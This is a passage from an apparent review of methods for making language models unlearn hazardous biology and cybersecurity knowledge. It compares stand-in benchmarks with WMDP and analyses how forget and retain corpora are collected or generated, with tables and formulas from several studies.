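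Copyright holders care about exact wording, which is easier to remove than the facts it conveys. In Shkabrii and colleagues' MUSE news runs, PINT reduced word-for-word recall to the level of the retrained model and kept 91% of the original utility. When they scored the same task with questions about the articles' facts, every method they tried lost at least a third of its utility before reaching the retrained model's level. Suppressing quotations is therefore weak evidence that a method can remove hazardous facts.

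Eldan and Russinovich note that the novels' many distinctive names may have helped their method, and they are unsure it would work on non-fiction or textbooks, where the target may be an idea. It is hard to see what generic substitute GPT-4 could offer for a standard laboratory technique.

Skill is the least tested of the three. Some WMDP cybersecurity questions require a model to reason about source code or interpret binary data rather than recall a fact. Among the stand-ins, physics comes closest to testing skill, but its forget corpus leaves out most equations and exercises, and Zephyr had little physics knowledge to remove.

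### The case for stand-ins, and the case against

Stand-ins allow some experiments that nobody could run on hazardous knowledge. Shkabrii and colleagues could decide exactly which facts about their invented people a model saw, how often, and in which combination, which no one can do for virology. They isolated a fault in RMU that is only partly visible in WMDP scores. Other researchers can also check the whole experiment, including whether the questions match the forget corpus, without risking the spread of dangerous information. If a method can't separate a made-up person's job from their degree, there is little reason to trust it to separate two uses of the same virus.

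The features that make a stand-in easy to control also tend to make it easy to remove. Maini and colleagues chose rare, private individuals partly because they expected facts about such people to be removable without harming the model. Jin and colleagues chose people because a person has clearer boundaries than a hazardous ability. Both choices are sensible for studying privacy, but they avoid the main problem with hazards, which is the unclear boundary between hazardous and benign knowledge. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) similarly distinguishes removing particular documents or identities from suppressing a whole domain while keeping the fields around it.

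The MMLU subjects match WMDP on all four properties better than the other substitutes do, and they reproduced WMDP's most important failure. Invented people are better for finding out why a method fails. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, concludes that no benchmark is inherently superior, which is fair in general but too cautious for choosing a substitute for hazardous knowledge.

### Whether rankings carry over

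If stand-ins are good substitutes for hazardous knowledge, the methods that do best on them should also do best on WMDP. In the most careful recent test, Shkabrii and colleagues compared seven methods on TOFU, MUSE, WMDP and two other tasks, tuning each one separately over about 2,400 settings in total. They scored the whole trade-off between forgetting and utility, with 1 as a perfect score. PINT averaged 0.95, and no other method averaged more than 0.90. PINT was also best, or within 1% of the best, on six of the eight benchmarks. So one method can do well on both stand-ins and hazards, although Shkabrii and colleagues developed PINT themselves, and averages can hide changes in how the other methods rank.

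Their results also show one reason methods can rank differently on different benchmarks. On TOFU, two methods scored higher on utility than the untouched model because they train on retained answers that are also in the utility test. Training on general text gives no such advantage when utility is measured with MMLU.

Studies disagree on whether RMU works better than an older method called SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on the forget data and agree with it elsewhere. Li and colleagues lowered Zephyr's score on WMDP biology to 31.2% with RMU but only to 43.8% with SCRUB, which also did more damage to MMLU. Chew and colleagues ranked SCRUB above RMU on both of their models, using real-world concepts as the targets. The models and data differ too much to attribute the reversal to the stand-in alone. But Li and colleagues plausibly suggest that SCRUB did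 poorly in their tests because it works badly when most of the relevant training examples are missing. An experimenter has all of those examples for TOFU but almost none for a hazard.

Rankings of unlearning methods aren't stable even within one stand-in for hazardous knowledge. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report results for ten existing methods on TOFU. Gradient difference ranked seventh on their combined score when the task was to forget 2 or 10 authors, but first when it was to forget 20. Chew and colleagues found that RMU clearly beat a rival method at one learning rate and clearly lost to it at a rate five times higher. Because settings alone can change the order this much, a single table of results can't show whether an order carries over to hazardous knowledge.

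Most comparisons change the model as well as the knowledge. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), for example, uses Zephyr-7B for WMDP but two other models for MUSE. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) adds a different method on each benchmark and includes RMU only on WMDP.

The MMLU subjects allow a cleaner comparison, because an experimenter can remove economics and biosecurity from the same model without teaching it anything first. Very low scores are still hard to interpret. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues present an economics accuracy of 14.2% as the strongest forgetting in their comparison, but a model that had lost its knowledge of economics would score about 25% by guessing. A score that far below chance suggests that the model is avoiding right answers, which requires some remaining knowledge, or that it can no longer handle the question format.

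## Collecting a forget corpus from existing documents

To remove a real hazard instead of a stand-in, an experimenter has to find suitable documents. Many experiments reuse the two corpora that Li and colleagues collected for WMDP, so their choices affect a large share of published results.

### The two WMDP procedures

Li and colleagues built their biology corpus from the research papers they had used to write the WMDP test questions. They collected the papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. The corpus has 24,453 papers, about 19 per question, so many probably never supplied a question of their own. Outsiders can't check this because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, the WMDP paper does not show which questions came from which papers.

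This procedure keeps the training text close to the forget questions but leaves the same gaps. For example, the questions barely cover release, so the corpus probably has little about it. The corpus also misses knowledge in other formats. O'Brien and colleagues note that it is almost entirely scientific papers, while the same knowledge could appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions.

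The procedure also collects a lot of harmless text, because whole papers include routine methods, statistics and summaries of earlier work. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract specialist terms from these papers and check that each was relevant to biological risk. They then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The remaining list still includes "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and the name of a standard liquid for growing cells.

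For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for terms related to the WMDP topics. They had the language model Mixtral-8x7B rate each passage from 0, for no technical content on offensive security, to 10, for very detailed content, and kept those that scored 9 or above. They instructed Mixtral to look for enough procedure, detail or code to carry out an attack, and not to count textbooks or lists of resources that lacked such detail.

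This search misses passages that don't use the chosen terms and anything published elsewhere, such as conference papers. The high cut-off also excludes most explanatory text, although 271 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions test background knowledge. The rating measures how detailed a passage is, so it doesn't distinguish text for attackers from text for defenders. Security staff write detailed attack instructions to test their own systems, and some of the search terms cover techniques that developers use to find bugs. Mixtral's ratings may also be unreliable, since it answered only 52% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly.

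Li and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the two corpora. They used RMU to remove both subjects from three models, and also tested each model on MMLU's virology and computer security questions. This table shows how much of its above-chance accuracy each model lost:

| Model | WMDP biology | Virology | WMDP cybersecurity | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 84% | 97% | 83% | 50% |
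| Yi-34B | 89% | 100% | 84% | 64% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82% | 63% | 79% | 40% |

All three models lost similar shares of their knowledge of both targets, but performance fell more on virology than on computer security in each model. This is surprising, since experts consider offensive and defensive knowledge harder to separate in cybersecurity. Choosing individual passages for cybersecurity may have spared more of the neighbouring subject than taking whole papers did for biology. But virology may also be closer to the WMDP biology questions than computer security is to the cybersecurity ones. Rating the biology papers passage by passage and repeating the removal would help distinguish between these explanations.

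### Labelling a whole training corpus

O'Brien and colleagues had to search all of their models' training data for hazardous biology. The data consisted of about 410 million web documents for pretraining and 89 million documents for annealing, a shorter final stage with more scientific and instructional text.

Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 terms they extracted from part of the WMDP biology corpus. It flags any document with at least two of them, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. In the second stage, ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier, checks the flagged documents and puts those that look harmless back into the training data.

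The team trained the classifier on about 198,000 documents. To help it recognize the target knowledge outside scientific papers, they included papers that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures and exams, along with web documents that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled. They set a low cut-off, so the classifier rejected a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two stages together removed 4.96% of the annealing documents, compared with 2.02% at a cut-off of 0.5.

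O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with each combination of filters:

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP biology, 868 cleaned questions | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
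| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters lowered the target scores by similar amounts, and none lowered MMLU by more than two points. The third model scored higher than the unfiltered one on the general average, but nearly all of that gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. I wouldn't read much into the gain, because LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points when the team trained two of the models further on multiple-choice questions.

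The blocklist caught 98% of the target papers in a test set. When that set contained only labelled documents from the WMDP project and rewritten versions of them, 58% of the documents the blocklist flagged were real targets. It was much less precise on the open web. Llama classified about 75,000 flagged web documents and found the target knowledge in only about 11% of them, even with instructions to count borderline cases. If that rate holds for the whole pretraining corpus, the blocklist removed about eight harmless documents for every relevant one.

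The two-stage filter also made odd mistakes, removing a Wikipedia page about a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices, and a programmers' discussion about protecting code from copying. O'Brien and colleagues found that non-technical writing about the pandemic was a common source of errors.

These mistakes do little harm in a pretraining filter because the model will still train on plenty of other reports about oil prices. If the same report were in a forget corpus, the model would be trained to forget it. A cut-off that works well for filtering could therefore do a lot of damage in unlearning.

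### Requests that are too narrow or too wide

Even a corpus that covers the subject well may not match what a particular model knows. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a forget set leaves out facts the model has learned or includes facts it never learned. The paper is motivated by privacy requests, in which the person asking for deletion can't see what the model has memorized.

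They chose 20 of TOFU's invented authors as targets and used 15 question–answer pairs about each, in three groups of five. The model learned the first two groups but never saw the third. It also learned all the pairs about the other 180 authors, which it was supposed to keep. The narrow request covered only the first group, and the wide request covered the first and third. Kim and colleagues then ran gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B for 60 steps and measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answers:

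| Facts | Before | After narrow request | After wide request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About the other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

After the narrow request, the model lost the omitted facts about the target authors only slightly more than it lost facts about everyone else. Most of the loss was therefore general damage, and forgetting five facts about a person did little to remove another five. The result may depend on the method, since RMU's effect spread from people's occupations to their majors in Shkabrii and colleagues' experiment.

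The wide request removed barely more of the target than the narrow one but did much more damage. It also did more damage at a similar level of forgetting. When the wide request had reduced the target probability to 0.350, the probability for the other authors had fallen to 0.435. When the narrow request had reduced the target probability to 0.327, the probability for the other authors was still 0.669.

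Kim and colleagues explain this with gradients. The gradient of a set of facts is the direction of change in the model's weights that raises the loss on those facts fastest. After one small step of gradient ascent on a forget set F, the loss on another set D changes by approximately:

$$\Delta L(D) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, and g_F and g_D are the gradients of the two sets. The inner product ⟨g_F, g_D⟩ is large and positive when the gradients point in similar directions, which means that forgetting F also damages D. In the wide request, F contains known facts K and never-learned facts N, so the damage to the retained facts R has two parts:

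$$\Delta L(R) \approx \eta\,\frac{|K|}{|F|}\,\langle g_K, g_R\rangle \;+\; \eta\,\frac{|N|}{|F|}\,\langle g_N, g_R\rangle$$

The first part is the damage from removing things the model knows. The second part is damage with no benefit, because there is nothing to remove. Kim and colleagues found that ⟨g_N, g_R⟩ was much larger than ⟨g_K, g_R⟩ throughout the run. This is probably because the model has no specific memory to weaken, so training can make an unfamiliar answer less likely only by weakening general abilities, such as writing a fluent sentence about an author. The approximation holds only for a single small step, but Kim and colleagues recomputed it at every step, and the measured damage agrees with it.

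They also compared three larger forget sets built without access to the original training data. In these, 54%, 68% and 91% of the facts fell outside the pairs that had taught the model about the authors, and the loss on retained facts rose by 0.11, 0.31 and 3.53 respectively. The order fits the explanation, but three sets are too few to establish a curve, and they differed in other ways.

This could be a serious problem for the WMDP corpora. After a correction for guessing, Zephyr-7B knew the answers to only about half of the biology questions and a quarter of the cybersecurity questions, so both corpora probably contain a lot that it never learned. Some of the damage that looks like entanglement could come from training the model to forget material it never learned. However, Kim and colleagues didn't test RMU, whose forget loss works differently.

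Kim and colleagues' solution is to prompt the model for information about the target, break its answers into single facts, and discard any that it doesn't repeat consistently. This works on facts about people and other named entities, but they say that procedural knowledge may need a different approach. For a hazard, the method would also require the model to write out the dangerous material.

### When a request names only a song or a book

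*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose the forget text when someone simply asks a model to stop reproducing a work. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 50 books and 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts. When a request names up to 50 works, the model should stop reciting them but still recite other works and answer factual questions about all of them. A passage counts as recitable if the model, given 100 characters, assigns at least a 0.1% probability to the exact next 100.

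The text of a work appears in many places besides its official copy. Jha and colleagues found parts of the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. Across their sources, they also found the lyrics in a Python file, a newspaper report and a restaurant review. Some of a song's words can also be older than the song. About a fifth of one song released in 2025 matched text in an older corpus, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

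Three methods searched for forget text automatically. Two used BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, one on a pretraining corpus and the other on a smaller corpus for a later stage of training. The third looked for exact matches in the smaller corpus. For comparison, another forget set was built from the passages that the test would score, which no real search could do.

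They then used each forget set with three unlearning methods. SimNPO is a simpler form of negative preference optimization, and UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own predictions with the correct next token marked down. RMU was the third. The table gives the average fall in recitable passages across three models, first for the requested works and then for the works that the model should have kept:

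| Source of forget text | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining corpus | 10.5% / 18.7% | 98.2% / 83.5% | 32.8% / 35.5% |
| BM25, smaller corpus | 6.8% / 20.1% | 92.9% / 86.5% | 37.4% / 48.2% |
| Exact matches, smaller corpus | 7.9% / 20.6% | 84.5% / 79.0% | 34.8% / 44.3% |
| The scored passages | 100% / 84.9% | 100% / 84.1% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

The same text could look useless with one method and highly effective with another. Every combination either left much of the requested works in place or also removed most of the other works. SimNPO did somewhat better on OLMo-3-32B, the largest of the six models it was tried on, where the searches reduced recitation of the requested works by 8 to 12 points more than recitation of the other works.

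More precise forget text protected general abilities better with two of the methods. With UNDIAL, the average on six general tests hardly changed after training on the scored passages, but fell by 1.3 to 5.3 points with the search results. With RMU, it fell by 5.9 points with the scored passages and 12.7 to 20.5 with the search results. SimNPO did worse on the general tests with the scored passages, probably because it had removed so little with the search results. The comparison is imperfect because the sets of scored passages were larger, which led to more training updates.

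Using precise text did not protect the other songs, however. Jha and colleagues suggest that works share phrases and sources, so forgetting one weakens another. In the SimNPO runs with the scored passages, the songs to be kept lost 99.5% of their recitable passages and the books lost 66.9%. This fits their explanation, although each request included only one or two books. Alternatively, the models may have learned to stop reciting altogether. The retain corpus was WikiText in every run, so nothing in the training encouraged the models to keep reciting other lyrics. Including other songs in the retain corpus would test this.

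Hazardous knowledge would be even harder to search for than a song, which has an official text to match. A fact about a virus can be worded in many ways, so a search for matching words would miss many of its sources.

### An order of decisions

Someone assembling a forget corpus could take the decisions in this order:

1. **Write down the boundary.** List the facts and skills to remove and the closest ones to keep. A subject name such as "virology" is too vague for a person or a language model to apply consistently.
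2. **Choose the sources.** Papers behind the forget questions are a good start, but add other formats and topics that the questions skip. Keep some questions whose source papers stay out of the corpus, to test whether forgetting generalizes.
3. **Choose the unit.** If the method trains against every token, select passages instead of whole documents.
4. **Set the cut-off on real search results.** Label a random sample by hand first. A test on tidy, labelled papers can make a search look far more precise than it is. A pretraining filter should lean towards catching everything, while a forget corpus should lean towards leaving harmless text out.
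5. **Check what the model knows.** Question the original model on the selected material and drop what it never learned. Different models will need different versions of the corpus, so a study that compares models should also report results on a shared version.
6. **Run a small trial with at least two unlearning methods.** Keep the number of training updates equal when comparing corpora. If only one method does badly, the corpus may not be at fault.

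## Generating a forget corpus with a language model

Collecting documents takes expert time, and the work starts again for each new hazard. Zhu and colleagues tried having a language model write the forget corpus, given only the name of the subject. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, the word "biosecurity" or "cybersecurity" and had it write a kind of textbook in three steps:

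1. Name ten subdomains of the subject.
2. For each subdomain, write 20 bullet points for each of four levels of reader: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. This gives 800 bullet points.
3. Write five chapters on each bullet point, or 4,000 chapters in all.

They then split the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest as the forget corpus.

The baselines were the expert corpora from WMDP and two cheaper alternatives. GPT-4o-mini also generated the keyword corpora, first listing a few subdomains and then producing isolated facts about them, 20,000 per subject. The filtered corpora consisted of existing text that matched the labels "Biology" and "Computer Science". Those labels cover whole sciences, so beating the filtered corpora is only weak evidence of beating text filtered for the hazard itself.

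Zhu and colleagues removed each subject from Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B with three methods: RMU, circuit breaking, and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which makes expert-sounding text on the subject less likely. They used WikiText as the retain corpus in every case. For each combination, they tried a grid of settings and averaged the three best runs.

### Working through the combined score

"Best" here means the highest unlearning utility, Zhu and colleagues' combined score for forgetting and damage. With its weights written out, the formula is:

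$$U = -\alpha S_f + \beta S_r$$

S_f is the percentage change in accuracy on the forget questions. S_r is the average percentage change on three general tests: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA. Zhu and colleagues set both weights, α and β, to 0.5.

For RMU on Mistral with the expert biology corpus, S_f is −54.2 and S_r is −5.2, so the utility is 0.5 × 54.2 − 0.5 × 5.2 = 24.5. The same calculation for all four corpora, from a starting accuracy of 67.5%, gives:

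| Forget corpus | Biology accuracy | S_f | S_r | U, equal weights | U, α = 0.1 and β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 30.9% | −54.2 | −5.2 | 24.5 | 0.7 |
| Generated | 30.9% | −54.2 | −9.4 | 22.4 | −3.1 |
| Filtered | 31.7% | −53.0 | −11.2 | 20.9 | −4.7 |
| Keyword | 45.7% | −32.3 | −4.8 | 13.7 | −1.1 |

The last column puts most of the weight on general ability. There, the keyword corpus scores higher than the generated one, even though it left Mistral with about half of its above-chance accuracy in biology. The ranking reverses when the weight on forgetting drops below about 0.17.

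This reversal is fragile. Zhu and colleagues chose their settings using equal weights, and might have chosen different runs with other weights. The published values of S_r also don't follow from the test scores printed beside them. Averaging the changes in those scores gives −3.2 for the expert corpus, −3.6 for the generated one and −2.5 for the keyword one. With these values, the generated corpus almost ties with the expert one at equal weights (25.3 against 25.5) and stays ahead of the keyword one at weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

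The raw accuracies are a safer guide. The expert and generated corpora both lowered Mistral's accuracy on the target knowledge to 30.9%, so their side effects can be compared at equal forgetting. The generated corpus did less damage to neighbouring subjects. Accuracy on MMLU's college biology questions fell from 72.9% to 60.4% with the expert corpus and to 66.0% with the generated one. In college medicine, it fell from 57.8% to 44.3% with the expert corpus and to 53.6% with the generated one. With circuit breaking on the same model, the generated corpus did more damage. It lowered college biology accuracy to 56.7%, compared with 69.7% for the expert corpus, and the model forgot slightly less of the target.

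### Other models and subjects

The generated corpus did much worse on Llama 3 under RMU. Biology accuracy started at 71.0% and fell to 27.8% with the expert corpus, but only to 49.2% with the generated one. The keyword corpus had no effect, leaving accuracy at 71.2%.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, later ran RMU on Llama 3 8B with the same generated corpus and got a different result. Biology accuracy fell to 33.0%, but MMLU also fell, from 63.8% to 45.0%. With the expert papers, biology accuracy fell to 28.4% and MMLU only to 59.1%. The generated text can apparently bring Llama 3 much closer to chance, but with a larger drop in MMLU than the expert papers cause. An experimenter who had only the generated corpus might attribute that drop to entanglement.

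Averaging Zhu and colleagues' published utilities over the six combinations of model and method gives a broader picture:

| Forget corpus | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (WMDP) | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| Generated | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Filtered | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| Keyword | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| CTFTime | – | 4.3 |

The generated corpus beat the keyword corpus in all six biology comparisons and four of the six in cybersecurity, but it beat the expert corpus in only three of twelve. Its cybersecurity average is higher than the expert corpus's only because of one combination, circuit breaking on Mistral, where the expert corpus ruined the model's mathematical ability. Without that combination, the expert corpus averages 17.6 and the generated corpus 16.8, a difference too small to rank them given the problems with the general-ability figures.

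Another team scraped the CTFTime corpus from write-ups of capture-the-flag contests, in which security enthusiasts solve hacking puzzles. Using it with RMU lowered Mistral's WMDP cybersecurity accuracy to 27.0% and left MMLU within 0.1 points of its starting value. But GSM8K fell from 50.2% to 4.5%, and on Llama 3 it fell from 75.3% to 1.8%. MMLU alone would not have revealed the damage to Mistral. The write-ups work through problems step by step, often with code and numbers, so RMU may have disrupted that style of reasoning along with the hacking knowledge, though nobody has tested this explanation.

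### Generated text against the Harry Potter novels

Zhu and colleagues also compared a generated Harry Potter textbook with excerpts from the novels, and the generated text had higher utility in all six combinations. Only three of these results are reliable. For two others, the paper reports identical test scores for both corpora. For the remaining one, it reports a 37.9% loss of general ability, but the loss calculated from the test scores is about 3%.

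RMU on Llama 3 is the clearest of the three. Unlearning with the excerpts lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the novels from 75.6% to 36.8%, but it also lowered GSM8K accuracy from 75.3% to 20.6%. Unlearning with the generated text lowered accuracy on the questions about the novels more, to 26.2%, and barely changed GSM8K accuracy from its original 75.3%.

This makes sense if the aim is to remove facts. Much of a novel is ordinary narrative and dialogue, so a method that trains against every sentence also trains against ordinary English. A textbook about the wizarding world states the facts directly and uses its distinctive names often. By the same reasoning, rewriting research papers as plain statements of the hazardous facts could reduce the damage from training against their routine passages. However, Harry Potter is an easy subject for a generator, because its training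 data includes extensive discussion of the books and it is unlikely to withhold details.

### Does variety help?

Zhu and colleagues expected that the intermediate steps would make the text more varied, and that this variety would improve forgetting. They tested this by removing the steps one at a time. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the passages share, so a lower value means more varied text.

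| Version of the pipeline | Biology Self-BLEU | Biology utility | Cybersecurity Self-BLEU | Cybersecurity utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.758 | 17.8 | 0.811 | 17.3 |
| No bullet points | 0.880 | 13.5 | 0.880 | 17.4 |
| No bullet points or reader levels | 0.899 | 12.7 | 0.903 | 17.8 |
| Straight to chapters | 0.930 | 14.2 | 0.930 | 16.9 |

The extra steps clearly made the text more varied, but it is less certain that they improved unlearning. Variety made almost no difference in cybersecurity. In biology, most of the full pipeline's lead over the simplest version comes from circuit breaking on Llama 3, where it scored 21.4 against 5.0. Without that combination, the full pipeline averages 17.1 and the simplest version 16.0. Under RMU, the simplest version did better on both models, scoring 26.8 against 22.4 on Mistral and 20.3 against 15.5 on Llama 3. The extra steps take few resources,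 so they are probably still worth using, but experimenters who plan to use RMU should try the simplest version too.

### Knowledge the generator lacks

A generator can't write facts it hasn't learned. It can also write facts that the target model never learned, a problem Kim and colleagues found in their tests with invented authors. The worst affected of their forget sets came from a language model freely recalling facts.

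One answer is to let the target model write its own forget corpus. Xu and colleagues' system, BiForget, asks the model for a list of topics in the subject and then prompts it about each one. It measures the variety of the n passages collected so far by their average distance from one another:

$$\text{Dist} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(h_i,h_j)\big)$$

Here h_i is a list of numbers that a separate language model computes to represent the meaning of passage i, and the cosine is close to 1 when two passages mean similar things. This stage of writing stops when a new batch changes the average by less than 0.001. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but it shows only that these prompts have stopped adding variety, so the corpus may still have large gaps.

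In biology, unlearning with RMU on the BiForget corpus lowered Llama 3's accuracy to 26.5% on the WMDP questions and left it at 62.7% on MMLU, both better than with the expert corpus. In cybersecurity, the BiForget corpus removed less knowledge than the expert corpus with all three unlearning methods tested. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of the subject, since it answered only 47.2% of the cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning.

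They also offer a theoretical argument for using the target model as the writer:

$$\|g(q)-g_f\| \le L\,W_1(q,p_f)$$

The left side is the gap between the average gradient on generated text, g(q), and the gradient on the real forget data, g_f. On the right, W₁ is a distance between the two distributions of text, and L is a constant. Xu and colleagues assume that a model's own text is closer to its training data than another model's text is, and conclude that the gradient on that text is more accurate. But the inequality only gives an upper bound on the error, and a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

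Zhu and colleagues' results on the same point are mixed. They used circuit breaking to compare biosecurity textbooks generated by different models. Mistral's own textbook worked better on Mistral than GPT-4o-mini's did (a utility of 29.0 against 21.5), but Llama 3's own textbook worked worse on Llama 3 than GPT-4o-mini's did (12.7 against 21.4). Llama 3 answered more WMDP biology questions correctly than Mistral, so the generating model's knowledge of the subject isn't the only thing that matters.

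### Knowledge the generator won't write

A generator may leave out hazardous material it has learned because it was trained to refuse harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues' prompts also steered the generator away from this material by asking for an "engaging, accessible, and age-appropriate" textbook. One of the two biosecurity samples in their paper discusses how to involve indigenous peoples in decisions, and the other describes the place of tea in Asian cultures.

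Surprisingly, such text lowers scores on questions about dangerous pathogens, probably because the methods disrupt a broad range of biological knowledge that includes the hazardous part. If so, the experiment can't show how closely the hazardous knowledge is tied to the rest, because the corpus didn't isolate it. Hazardous and benign biology would look more entangled than they are.

BiForget adds a second stage meant to draw out material that ordinary prompts miss. To the extent that this works, the forget corpus becomes dangerous and needs the same protection as the questions that Li and colleagues withheld. Other researchers then can't freely inspect or reuse the generated text, which makes it less convenient.

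### A boundary nobody has inspected

In Zhu and colleagues' pipeline, a person chooses one word and GPT-4o-mini determines what it covers. The words "biosecurity" and "cybersecurity" mostly refer to defence. The cybersecurity samples printed in the paper are about learning from incidents and sharing information on threats, which is the kind of knowledge Li and colleagues wanted a model to keep.

The test scores don't show that the generated text was worse in this respect. Averaged over the six combinations, accuracy on MMLU's questions about computer security, which defenders need to know, fell sharply with both corpora, from 71.5% to 40.1% with the generated one and to 36.3% with the expert one.

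Zhu and colleagues checked relevance by having two large language models choose between pairs of samples. The models usually chose the generated text over the alternatives, including the expert biology papers. But they were judging relevance to the subject's name, so they could choose benign text such as a chapter on hospital hygiene, which is highly relevant to biosecurity. Jha and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate the forget set itself instead of taking it as given, which seems especially important when no person has read it.

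The pipeline's topics can be checked with little effort before the model writes any chapters. An expert could read the ten subdomains and 800 bullet points and remove the defensive and routine ones. The rejected points could then serve as prompts for retain text.

*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) specifies only what the model should keep, so nobody has to define the hazard or anticipate every harmful topic. The model generates text freely, and training pushes its predictions on that text towards random guessing while a retain corpus protects the chosen abilities. This could suit a model with one narrow task, but it can't be used to measure how entangled a particular hazard is with benign knowledge, because it targets everything outside the retain corpus.

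### Retain text from an unlearned model

Language models can also generate retain data. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) took a Mixtral-8x7B model that Li and colleagues had already modified with RMU, asked it WMDP questions, and used its answers as retain data. They reviewed every answer by hand and regenerated some to keep hazardous biology out, then added ordinary conversations from a public dataset. Their forget data combined WMDP questions paraphrased by GPT-4o-mini with prompts from two safety benchmarks.

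The retain answers are on the same topics as the forget questions, which is hard to achieve with Wikipedia text. But that Mixtral model had also lost much of its general virology knowledge, so it is a poor source for the benign virology that a retain corpus most needs to protect. Training on its answers could damage the next model in the same way. The hand review was for hazardous content, so it could have missed answers that were harmless but wrong or empty. A model that still had its virology knowledge would probably write better retain text, if it were given a list of benign topics and its answers were reviewed in the same way.

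## Choosing the retain set: neighbouring subjects or general text

Li and colleagues used WikiText as the retain set for both subjects they wanted to remove, biology and cybersecurity, because RMU worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. They had also collected a retain corpus for each subject, but did not train with either. For biology, they sampled PubMed papers from across the field, leaving out those in the forget corpus and using keywords to exclude the topics of the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for ordinary computing topics such as databases, operating systems and web development. They released both retain corpora and encouraged other researchers to develop methods that could make better use of them.

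WikiText is still a common choice. Zhu and colleagues used it because earlier work had, and so did Ling, Xiao and colleagues in *RA$^2$* (October 2026). Li and colleagues chose it for one method, RMU, but it has become a default for methods that may not share RMU's problem with near-domain text.

The unused biology corpus may also protect less than it appears to. Ordinary virology shares much of its vocabulary with the WMDP questions, so a keyword filter that excludes their topics probably excludes a lot of harmless virology too. After Li and colleagues ran RMU on Yi-34B with WikiText, the model's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, but its activations on the unused corpora were about as large as before. The size of an activation indicates little about its content, but if a corpus had contained a lot of virology, the activations on it would probably have changed somewhat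 in size.

### How near-domain text could restore removed knowledge

Li and colleagues' reason for avoiding near-domain text was that the model might relearn what it had just lost. RMU's two losses show how this could happen. The forget loss pushes each token's activation, h, towards a fixed random vector, c**u**, while the retain loss pulls it back towards its original value, h₀. If the same sentence appeared equally often in both corpora, training would try to minimize:

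$$\|h-c\,\mathbf{u}\|_2^2+\alpha\,\|h-h_0\|_2^2$$

The minimum is at:

$$h=h_0+\frac{c\,\mathbf{u}-h_0}{1+\alpha}$$

If a sentence appeared in both the forget and retain sets, the α of 1,200 that Li and colleagues used for Zephyr-7B would let the activation move less than 0.1% of the way to the random vector, so the model would keep almost all its knowledge of that sentence. Real corpora share terms and phrases more often than whole sentences, so near-domain text would cancel only part of the forget loss.

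If this explanation is right, an α that suits WikiText is too high for near-domain text, and a lower value might let the model forget hazardous knowledge while keeping benign knowledge. Li and colleagues published no scores for the near-domain corpora, so it's unclear how much worse those corpora performed or whether a lower α would have helped. The risk is greater with methods that use ordinary training as the retain loss, because ordinary training can teach the model new facts as well as preserve old ones.

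### What the model lost with WikiText

Li and colleagues scored Zephyr-7B on the whole of MMLU and separately on four subjects close to the removed knowledge:

| MMLU subject | Questions | Before RMU | After RMU | Correct answers lost | Effect on MMLU average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 144 | 68.1% | 63.2% | 7 | 0.05 points |
| Virology | 166 | 52.4% | 25.9% | 44 | 0.31 points |
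| College computer science | 100 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1 | 0.01 points |
| Computer security | 100 | 65.0% | 45.0% | 20 | 0.14 points |
| All 57 subjects | About 14,000 | 58.1% | 57.1% | About 140 | 1.0 points |

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) lists 15,908 questions for MMLU, including practice and validation questions that experimenters don't normally score. The test itself has about 14,000. The virology percentages match a set of 166 questions, with 87 answered correctly before RMU and 43 after.

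The change in the average is the sum of the changes in each subject, weighted by its share of the questions:

$$\Delta_{\text{MMLU}}=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\Delta_i$$

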